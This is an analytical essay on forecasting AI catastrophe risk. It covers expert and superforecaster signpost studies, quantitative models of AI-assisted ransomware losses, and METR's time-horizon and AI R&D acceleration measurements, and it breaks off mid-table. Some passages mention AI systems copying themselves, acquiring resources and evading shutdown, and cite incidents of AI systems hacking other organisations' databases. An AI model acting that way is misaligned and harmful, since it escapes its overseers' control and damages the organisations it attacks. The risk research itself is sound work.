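Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. A certain event has a 20 percent chance of happening within five years. If it happens, the forecaster will raise the estimate to 30 percent, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 5 percent. These numbers are consistent, because their weighted average equals today's estimate: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. The estimate will either rise 20 points or fall 5, so the expected shift, ignoring direction, is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

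A more dramatic event can score far lower. Suppose the forecaster would raise the estimate to 90 percent if an AI system seized control of a country's army, but gives this only a 0.1 percent chance. If it doesn't happen, the estimate falls only to 9.92 percent. The expected shift is about 0.16 points, a fiftieth of the first event's. Someone who watched only for this event would almost certainly not see it, and would learn very little from its absence.

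A terrible event can also leave a risk forecast unchanged. In the data files for the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, one participant gives a 15 percent chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people. Their estimate of catastrophe is 3 percent whether or not the attack happens, so the question is not useful as a signpost for that participant.

Percentage points work badly for people who think the risk is tiny. Someone at 0.1 percent would expect their forecast to move by only 0.2 points, on average, even if they learned for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. The institute therefore measures how much of a person's uncertainty an answer would remove. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, which for a probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when the person is certain and 1 at 50 percent. A question's informativeness is the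 expected fall in H divided by the current H.

In the first example, H is 0.469 at 10 percent, 0.881 at 30 percent and 0.286 at 5 percent. The expected value of H after the answer is 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.405, so the question removes about 14 percent of the uncertainty on average. The army question removes about 0.5 percent. A question that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove 100 percent.

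The institute calls this measure "value of information", but it concerns beliefs, not decisions. Suppose a government will act if the estimate passes 25 percent. The first event would make it act. Another event, with a 50 percent chance, might move the estimate to either 20 percent or zero. Its expected shift is larger, at 10 points, but the government would not act either way. A register written for a particular decision should therefore rank the first event higher.

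### Conditional trees

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to find informative questions. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000) by 2100, then named an event that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would raise their estimate a lot. Most also named events for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. The resulting diagram, a conditional tree, shows how far each event would change the final probability. The interviewers offered $1,000 for the best questions.

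The interviewees' ideas were often vague. One described a "warning shot" in which AI leaves many people without control of their own lives. The institute's question writers turned this into a list of thresholds, and meeting any one of them by 2030 would count. For example, AI systems might have frozen the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for a year, or kept at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Thresholds like these might have helped the Army 21 participants with their political signposts, though they exclude any harm that stays just below them.

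The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. They also rated popular AI questions from public forecasting sites, such as whether AI could answer questions about a novel. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is good evidence that asking experts for signposts works better than borrowing popular questions, at least in the raters' judgment. But all eight raters doubted that AI would cause extinction, putting the risk at 0.25 percent on average.

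The highest score, 6.3 percent, went to a question about whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective global response. That event would be informative, but it would come too late to help prevent such a disaster. The measure doesn't account for how much time a signpost leaves to act, which Dewar treated as essential, so a register should record that time separately.

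The question about frozen assets and elections came second, at 3.55 percent, mostly because of one superforecaster. They gave the event a 0.5 percent chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Half of their original estimate therefore came from futures in which the event occurred (0.005 × 10 = 0.05 percent). The question scored 25 percent for this person and averaged about 0.5 percent for the other seven. Rare events can evidently be good signposts for someone whose overall estimate is very low.

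McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters about combinations of events, and seven people gave forecasts for all 16 possible sets of answers to four yes-or-no questions. If all four alarming events happened, their average estimate of the risk would be 10.7 times as high. If none happened, it would fall to about 0.3 times its current level, a combined effect that could not be seen by asking about each event separately.

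### An adversarial collaboration

In its other study, the institute looked for questions that would bring two opposed groups closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had earlier put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this second group.

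The groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of this small convergence came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the growing political response to AI as the reason.

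Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and by the end each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for near-term questions and collected forecasts on the most promising. The table shows a selection, with all figures in percent. Each figure is a separate group median, so the two conditional estimates in a row need not average to the group's overall estimate.

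| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25 | 25 / 23 | 1 | 1.0 / 0.10 |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20 | 6 / 32 | 3 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
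| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk from AI reaches 5 percent | 30 | 28 / 17 | 5 | 1.0 / 0.02 |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5 | 40 / 19 | 2 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10 | 20 / 24 | 20 | 0.12 / 0.10 |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80 | 21 / 21 | 10 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

The question about METR narrowed the disagreement the most. For a typical pair, with one person from each group, the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, leaving about 95 percent of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any one near-term question could explain roughly 5 to 10 percent of the gap. They didn't ask about several questions at once, so adding these percentages wouldn't show how much the whole set would explain.

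Questions that would narrow the gap between two people's risk estimates are hard to find. People with consistent beliefs don't expect their own estimates to change, on average, when they learn the answer. If two people give an event the same chance, the expected gap between their estimates also stays the same, unless the answer would reverse which of them is more worried. So to narrow the gap in percentage points, a question usually has to be about an event whose likelihood they dispute.

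Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of an ideal question. Alice puts the risk at 1 percent and Bob at 40 percent. Both would put it at 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1 percent if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice gives that growth a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent, so they would almost agree by 2030, once they knew whether it had happened. The real participants disagreed about how likely the METR finding was, at 25 percent against 1 percent. But if METR made that finding, the median skeptic would still put the risk at only 1 percent, while the median concerned participant would put it at 25 percent.

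### Signposts that inform only one group

The two groups' most informative questions hardly overlapped. Concerned participants cared most about whether researchers could make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Skeptics cared most about whether technologies capable of killing everyone were likely, and whether AI systems would seek power in practice. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6 percent, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change.

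In the conditional trees study, experts and superforecasters would move their risk estimates in opposite directions if the world still had no aligned artificial general intelligence (a broadly capable AI system with good evidence of safety) by 2070. The experts' estimates would rise by half on average. The superforecasters' would fall by a fifth, perhaps because they thought such a world would probably have no general AI of any kind. A register should therefore record whose estimate a signpost would move and in which direction.

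The forum post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another use for a disagreement like this, in which one forecaster puts their own probabilities into the other's breakdown of the problem and sees what total they get. A published register would make this easy, because readers could keep its list of assumptions and change only the numbers.

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. That makes sense, since superforecasters who raised their median to 5 percent would presumably have learned something alarming, but the question is a poor signpost because it doesn't identify what they learned. If forecasters all waited for one another to react, they might also all respond late to the same news.

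Six questions had zero value for the median member of either group. They included mandatory testing of AI systems and average American economic growth of at least 4 percent a year, both of which are often discussed as important signs. Some questions scored zero because of how they were worded. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, but they would learn nothing from four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this, which one participant thought would be easy to produce.

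Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as claims about cause and effect. A forecaster might say that risk will be higher if the government passes strict AI laws, even though the laws themselves would reduce it, because politicians would pass them only after frightening events. Such a law could be both a signpost of danger and a useful shaping action.

Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flag" for an event that would change an estimate greatly but is unlikely to happen. If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. The skeptics gave this about a 0.2 percent chance, so it ranked low on informativeness. Dropping such unlikely but serious events from a register would repeat the problem with Dewar's rule for shortening lists. It would be better to list a few red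 flags separately, each with a planned response, since checking whether one has happened takes almost no effort.

### Disagreements too slow for a near-term signpost

Much of the gap concerned events long after 2030. Both groups thought it likely that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median estimate was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the skeptics.

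The two groups also came much closer on a longer period and a wider range of harms. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole millennium. A forecast of catastrophe "by 2100" therefore rests on an unstated assumption about pace, and little that happens before 2030 would test whether the transition takes decades or centuries.

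Results were similar for the experts in the conditional trees study. Questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 removed 5.9 percent of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.6 percent for questions resolving by 2030. The study had only 11 experts, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference persisted when the researchers left out any one expert or question.

Some of the disagreement was also about what counts as evidence. Skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. A single event is unlikely to settle this dispute. A register can still list the disputed view as an assumption with no known signpost before a stated date, so that readers know not to treat a few uneventful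 years as reassurance.

### Whether people update as they expect

All these scores depend on people knowing how they would react to news. McCaslin and colleagues could partly check this because the superforecasters rated most of the questions twice, about two months apart. For questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.03, so the first set was almost useless for predicting the second. The first ratings took a minute each and the second about 20 minutes, and the wording of a few questions changed in between. But the superforecaster who gave the frozen-assets question its 25 percent score had earlier given it 1.8 percent, with the same wording. If that forecaster had repeated the first answer, the group's average for the question would have fallen from 3.55 percent to below 1 percent.

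The scores were steadier for questions resolving from 2050 to 2070, with an overall correlation of 0.99, but that figure reflects a few high-scoring questions. Among questions that scored below 1 percent, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4. A register's author should therefore rate each signpost at least twice, some weeks apart, and drop any precise ranking that changes between ratings.

Participants also gave answers that couldn't all be true. Someone might put the overall risk at 10 percent, the chance of an event at 50 percent, and the risk if it happens at 30 percent. The cases where the event happens would then contribute 15 percentage points of risk (0.5 × 30), more than the total. Survey software can catch this error, as the institute's did, but not a consistent set of numbers that fails to describe how the person will behave.

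People may also interpret an event differently once it happens. Participants who considered AI dangerous might picture an AI system resisting powerful governments that tried to turn it off, while skeptics might picture a minor incident that technically met the definition. If such an incident occurred, the first group might say it wasn't what they had meant. A short description of the mildest event that would still count would make that harder to claim.

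Experience in other fields suggests that changes of mind are often hard to identify. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said someone had updated their beliefs, 24 percent said no one had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many in the last group had refined their theory without giving it up. A register that required a new number after each signpost would at least show whether a refinement had changed the estimate.

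Most of the 2023 answers can't be tested directly until their questions resolve in 2030, but one question may already be settled in substance. AI systems have since made breakthroughs in mathematics, which the skeptics had given a 20 percent chance and the concerned group 10 percent. By the participants' own answers, this should raise the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and leave the median concerned participant's at 20 percent. The breakthroughs are therefore a weak signpost for catastrophe, even though both groups thought them unlikely.

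Some forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament, where it found the skeptics, have also resolved, and both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI achieved a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which superforecasters had expected in 2035 and experts in 2030. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to AI test results that occurred.

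The Forecasting Research Institute does not settle how much near-term accuracy should affect trust in someone's estimate for 2100, but the results show a weakness in scoring signposts one at a time. A forecaster can truthfully say that no single test result would change their estimate, then be surprised by ten in a row and never revise it. A register could prevent this with an entry for the forecaster's overall record, such as a promise to reconsider the model after three surprises in the same direction.

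The Forecasting Research Institute now has a faster way to test whether people update as they expect. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as the public. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reports that experts expect AI to affect society greatly by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast. The fourth survey, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered the assumption that AI will speed up its own development, which some experts think could lead to an explosion in capabilities. In 2026, the eighth survey was the first to repeat a question from the original survey, about AI's effect on society by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the eighth survey also covered when artificial general intelligence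 will arrive and how quickly METR's measured time horizons will grow.

Repeated surveys show whether opinions changed, but not whether each person's opinion changed as they had predicted. To check this, the panel could ask its members what arrival date they would give if the time horizon passed a certain length within a year, and what date they would give if it didn't. A year later, it could ask them for the date again and compare each answer with the one that member had given for the outcome that occurred.

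The wording of the panel's questions can also mislead readers. The institute revised its first report and launch post after an error involving a "metaprediction" question, which asks forecasters to predict how other people will answer. A 23 percent forecast on such a question estimates the share of respondents who will choose an answer, but readers can easily mistake it for a 23 percent chance that the event will happen. A register that used "superforecasters raise their estimate" as a signpost could cause the same confusion, so each entry should make clear whether it concerns an event or people's opinions about it.

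## A cyberattack risk model with many estimated parameters

Carlsmith's estimate rests on six probabilities, few enough for a reader to examine each one. A more detailed model can have dozens of inputs, which makes the load-bearing assumptions harder to find. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, for attackers ranging from amateur fraudsters to state intelligence services. Each model estimates how much more damage the attackers could do each year with help from AI. The researchers, led by a team at SaferAI, call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

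### From attackers to dollars

Every model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss from each success. In one scenario, criminals use ransomware to lock the data of small and medium-sized businesses and demand payment. Without AI, Murray and colleagues estimate 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4 percent chance of success and a loss of about $0.8 million per successful attack, for a total of roughly $102 million a year.

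These factors have inputs of their own. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, given that the previous step succeeded. The loss is about $650,000 in recovery costs plus the average ransom. About 30 percent of victims pay, and the researchers estimate the mean payment at $550,000, so the ransom averages $165,000 across all victims.

That mean payment depends on a bold assumption. A survey gave a typical payment of $106,000, which the researchers multiplied by about five, the ratio of mean to median in older data on ransom demands. Even if the mean payment were only $106,000, the loss per attack would fall by just 16 percent, from $815,000 to $682,000, so the assumption is not load-bearing for that estimate.

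As a check, the researchers scaled up the criminals' income in the model to cover all similar groups. They got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in ransoms that victims reportedly paid worldwide in 2024. This check would reveal a total that was far off, but not errors that cancel out, such as twice as many attackers each making half as many attempts. It also doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up 80 percent of the loss.

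### Benchmark scores and two kinds of expert

The models represent AI capabilities using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench takes its tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses flaws that people found in real software. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes asking experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest an AI system can solve, then estimate the value a given factor would take when attackers have that system.

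For the ransomware scenario, each expert answered this question for ten factors, with five tasks per factor. Each of the 50 answers included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two, so each expert gave 200 numbers per round. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part, and they completed two rounds with a discussion in between.

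Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different professional profiles, such as a malware specialist and a threat analyst. Each simulated expert estimated the same kinds of values, and a Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers. Each run drew all its values from a single expert, to preserve any tendency of that expert to be pessimistic across factors.

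The researchers still had to convert an AI system's test results into a "hardest task". The experts had assumed that a system able to solve one task could solve all the easier ones, but real systems don't always do this. One system solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. It had solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones.

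### What the models estimated

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected losses. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected losses fell. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder these attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found that part of the drop came from how the experts expressed their uncertainty. The experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates without AI, which removed some of the very high values that had raised the average.

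For ransomware against smaller businesses, the simulated experts' most likely total was $103 million a year with the AI of October 2025, and the middle 90 percent of runs ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI able to solve the hardest tasks, the most likely total rose to $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The improvement in AI roughly doubled the most likely total, while the top of each range was about 100 to 200 times the bottom.

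The human experts expected much larger increases in this scenario than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. If two quantities are each 70 percent lower, their product is 91 percent lower.

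The choice of expert can therefore change the risk estimate more than replacing 2025's AI with AI that solves every task. This choice is a load-bearing assumption for the eight scenarios that had only simulated experts, but a sensitivity test of the models' inputs would miss it because it isn't an input.

### Three ways to search the inputs

An invented example with the same four factors shows what such tests can find. Each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to take its low or high value. When all four are low, losses are $50 million a year. A government will fund a new defense program if it expects losses above $250 million.

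| Factor | Low value | High value | Annual loss if only this factor is high | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 20 | $100 million | 20% |
| Attempts per attacker | 100 | 120 | $60 million | 1% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | $100 million | 20% |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $3 million | $150 million | 45% |

Changing one input at a time is the quickest method, but it can miss the effect of changing several together. Here no single change brings the loss to $250 million, but 6 of the 16 possible combinations of the four factors exceed that limit. For example, 20 attackers and a loss of $3 million per success give $300 million. An analyst who changed only one input at a time might wrongly conclude that none of the four assumptions is load-bearing. Nuclear analysts handle this by grouping related assumptions, but it is less obvious which ones to group when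 there are dozens of inputs.

Variance-based analysis varies all the inputs at once and divides the variance of the result among them. An input's share is Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y), where Y is the result and X is the input. The numerator measures how much the average result varies as X varies.

In a product of independent factors, each factor's share of the variance is its c² (its variance divided by the square of its mean) divided by the c² of the whole product. The loss per success has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 (in millions of dollars), so its c² is 0.25. The values for the other factors are 0.111 for attackers, 0.111 for the chance of success and 0.008 for attempts. The c² of the whole product is 1.25 × 1.111 × 1.111 × 1.008 − 1 = 0.556, so the loss per success accounts for 0.25 / 0.556, or 45 percent, of the variance. The four shares add up to 86 percent, and the remaining 14 percent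 comes from interactions, meaning effects that depend on more than one factor.

This ranking shows where better data would reduce the uncertainty most, but it doesn't depend on the government's limit. If the limit were $80 million, a high value for any one of three factors would be enough to exceed it, but the shares would not change. The shares also don't show whether high or low values are dangerous.

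Murray and colleagues used a related measure, which compares the whole distribution of results before and after the analyst fixes one factor. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so the measure did not produce a short list of assumptions to watch.

**Scenario discovery**, one of the quantitative methods RAND built on ABP, looks for the conditions under which a plan fails. Groves and Lempert (2007) applied it to water management in California in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*. Analysts run a model many times with different inputs, mark the runs in which the plan fails, and use an algorithm to search for a simple description of those runs. In the cycle described in RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, decision-makers then use the resulting scenarios to look for better options or weigh the ones they have.

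The description is a "box", a set of ranges for some of the inputs. *REDS* (2019), a paper on improving these searches, explains that analysts judge a box by its density and coverage. Density is the share of runs in the box that are bad, and coverage is the share of all bad runs that the box contains. In the example, the box "loss per success is $3 million" contains 8 combinations, including all 6 bad ones, so its density is 75 percent and its coverage is 100 percent. Adding the condition "there are 20 attackers" leaves 4 combinations, all of them bad. Density rises to 100 percent, but coverage falls to 67 percent, because the box now omits the two combinations that are bad because of a high chance of success.

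Either box would make a good register entry, because it specifies a combination to watch and the decision that combination would change. The search also shows that the number of attempts never changes whether the limit is passed, so the government could stop tracking attempts.

That conclusion holds only within the ranges the analyst chose. If attackers could make 130 attempts instead of 120, high values for the first three factors would give $260 million even with the lower loss per success, a case that neither box contains. The algorithm can also make mistakes. A common algorithm starts with a box containing all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from its edge. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) warns that very thin slices can lead it to cut off the ends of a range that should have stayed whole. An analyst might then report a condition that doesn't matter.

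Scenario discovery is the best of the three for a register because it starts from a decision. But someone must first choose the limit, and Murray and colleagues don't set one.

### Assumptions that no parameter represents

All three methods can test only the inputs a model has. Suppose the example leaves out safeguards that keep most attackers from using the AI system, and only 30 percent of the attacks it counts would take place. Even the worst combination then falls from $720 million to $216 million, and no combination exceeds the government's limit. The assumption that every attacker has access mattered more than any of the four factors, but testing those factors would not have revealed it.

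Murray and colleagues make the same assumption openly. They left out the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards, but they suggest that a later version could include it. Turning an assumption into an input is the surest way to find out whether it is load-bearing.

The example also treats the four factors as independent. If AI capability moved all four up or down together, the average loss would rise from about $248 million to $385 million. The researchers reduce this problem by tying the estimates to benchmark scores and using one expert's estimates in each run. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

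The table lists some of the models' main assumptions. The researchers state the first five, but readers have to infer the last three from how the models work.

| Assumption | Stated or implicit | Likely effect on real losses if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can use all of the AI system's abilities | Stated | Lower than estimated |
| Defenders don't improve their defenses in response | Stated | Lower |
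| Routes to success that the models omit add nothing | Stated | Higher |
| The number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success | Stated | Probably higher |
| Experts' averages allow for rare, enormous losses | Stated | Higher |
| Two AI systems with the same score are equally useful to attackers | Implicit | Either |
| Each additional attack costs its victim as much as earlier ones did | Implicit | Either |
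| Newcomers succeed as often as established criminals | Implicit | Lower |

Expert review is unlikely to catch implicit assumptions. Murray and colleagues tested a reviewer by secretly changing 3 of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and noticing a wrong number is easier than noticing that one is missing. Dewar's question about what a plan's authors must believe is better suited to finding missing assumptions.

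### Do benchmark scores track harm?

The models' most important assumption is that an AI system's benchmark scores indicate how much harm attackers could do with it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect the two, which is why they rely on experts. They also admit that the benchmarks are a poor match for some of the quantities they are used to estimate. For example, they use Cybench to estimate the outcome of ransom negotiations, although neither benchmark tests negotiation, and they suspect that the size of the ransom has little to do with either score.

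Even a good test of technical skill might not help much in estimating the number of attackers. Some of the human experts argued that the main obstacle for a new ransomware group is gaining the trust of other criminals, which AI may not help with. Others thought newcomers could manage without that trust, at least in countries with weak law enforcement. Experts could therefore agree about what an AI system can do and still disagree about how many people would use it to commit crimes.

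Evidence from 2026 makes the technical part of the assumption more plausible. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* cites incidents in which AI systems hacked into other organizations' databases. These show that the systems' hacking skills work outside tests, which makes a high score harder to dismiss as mere skill at puzzles. But the incidents don't show how many more criminals would attack, how often they would succeed or what their victims would lose, so the incidents can't confirm any particular conversion from scores to dollars. They also point to a gap in the models, which count human attackers but leave out AI systems that break in without a human attacker.

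The same score may also mean different things for different systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially because advanced AI's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. An attacker with better tools might get much more out of a system than one would expect from its score.

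The scale also stops at its hardest task, so the models produce the same estimate for every AI system that can solve it, however much more capable the system becomes. The "current" results date from October 2025. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so these results are not a reliable description of systems in late 2026.

The methodology paper suggests a signpost for this assumption. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses but recorded losses don't change, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model and review its estimates. A smaller increase would be much harder to detect. Murray and colleagues cite a survey that found the average ransom payment fell by half between 2024 and 2025, a change about as large as the doubling that the simulated experts expected from much better AI. Better defenses could also keep losses down while AI made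 attackers more dangerous.

Controlled studies that compare people's success with and without AI would test the technical part of the assumption more directly, but they are expensive, sometimes impossible, and limited to systems that already exist. A register for these models should therefore have separate entries for whether scores reflect real hacking ability and whether that ability leads to greater losses. Controlled studies and incidents could be signposts for the first entry, and yearly losses, adjusted for changes in defenses, could be signposts for the second.

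## METR's measurements of the pace of AI progress

Murray and colleagues had no verifiable data connecting benchmark scores with harm. Forecasters estimating when advanced AI will arrive have more data, namely METR's time horizons and its 2026 estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. The AI Futures Project uses both, and an error in either could distort several published forecasts at once.

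### How METR fits a time horizon

METR assembles tasks, mostly from software work, that take skilled people from a few seconds to many hours. It pays people to attempt them and takes the geometric average of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. METR estimates the length of tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions. AI systems then attempt the same tasks.

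A system usually completes short tasks and fails long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve to the system's results. One way to write the curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon (the value of t at which P is 50 percent), and k sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

If h is 10 hours and k is 0.86, the same system has a horizon of 10 hours at a 50 percent success rate, about 2 hours at 80 percent and about 3 minutes at 99 percent. A forecaster who uses the 50 percent horizon is assuming that a system that fails half the time on tasks of that length is good enough for the milestone. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the AI system works, which might be only 20 minutes for a 10-hour task.

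In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2024. In January 2026 it revised the measure, expanding the set from 170 to 228 tasks and adding many long ones. The new version gives a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives a figure of about 3.5 months for more recent systems, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

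In the toy timeline model, the time horizon grows from 10 hours to 160, which takes 28 months at the 2025 rate but 14 at the fastest of these rates. The choice of which years to include in the trend is therefore a load-bearing assumption, even though every version uses real data.

### What the time horizon assumes

The tasks have to represent real work. *METR Time Horizons* warns that the faster trend could be an artifact of the tasks METR chose, since they cover only coding, which AI developers concentrate on. As a check, the post reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024.

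That check is weaker than it looks, because two benchmark indexes can share a bias if most benchmarks favor tasks whose results computers can check automatically. Code and mathematics are such tasks, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a system for correct results. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, found a clear acceleration in several measures but cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

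METR has answered part of this criticism with its own tests. It rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as unclear goals, and found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both messier and less messy ones. In a later comparison with other fields, it found much shorter horizons for some work, such as operating a computer through its screen, but these horizons grew at a similar rate. These results support using the trend more than using any particular horizon.

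The human times must also be sound. METR found that a software project's maintainers resolved its issues 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors did. It therefore treats the horizon as a comparison with a skilled newcomer, not with an employee who knows the code. If the right comparison is with someone 8 times faster, every horizon shrinks by a factor of 8, or three doublings. With a doubling time of 4 months, that delays a forecast by 12 months. The measured doubling time would still be right unless familiarity helps more on long tasks than on short ones.

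Finally, forecasters assume that the trend will continue. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives one possible interpretation of the 2024 speed-up, which is that it came from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If so, the speed-up could fade once developers have exploited the innovation. *METR Time Horizons* accordingly includes a scenario in which doubling times return to 7 months by the end of 2026.

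METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One difficulty is that the method needs tasks that the best systems fail. If the longest tasks are four times as long as the current time horizon, and the horizon doubles every 4 months, it will reach their length in 8 months. Replacing them is slow because timing one person on a 160-hour task takes a month of full-time work. A register should therefore record the length of METR's longest tasks, so that readers can see when the horizon will soon be too long for those tasks to measure.

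### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's other measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

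*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. The records showed when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

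METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fed since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and puts the current trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

### Measured growth and judged causes

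The assessment's findings range from a calculation on test scores to an educated guess:

| Finding | METR's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index scores, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Measured |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Measured, but someone must choose the analysis |
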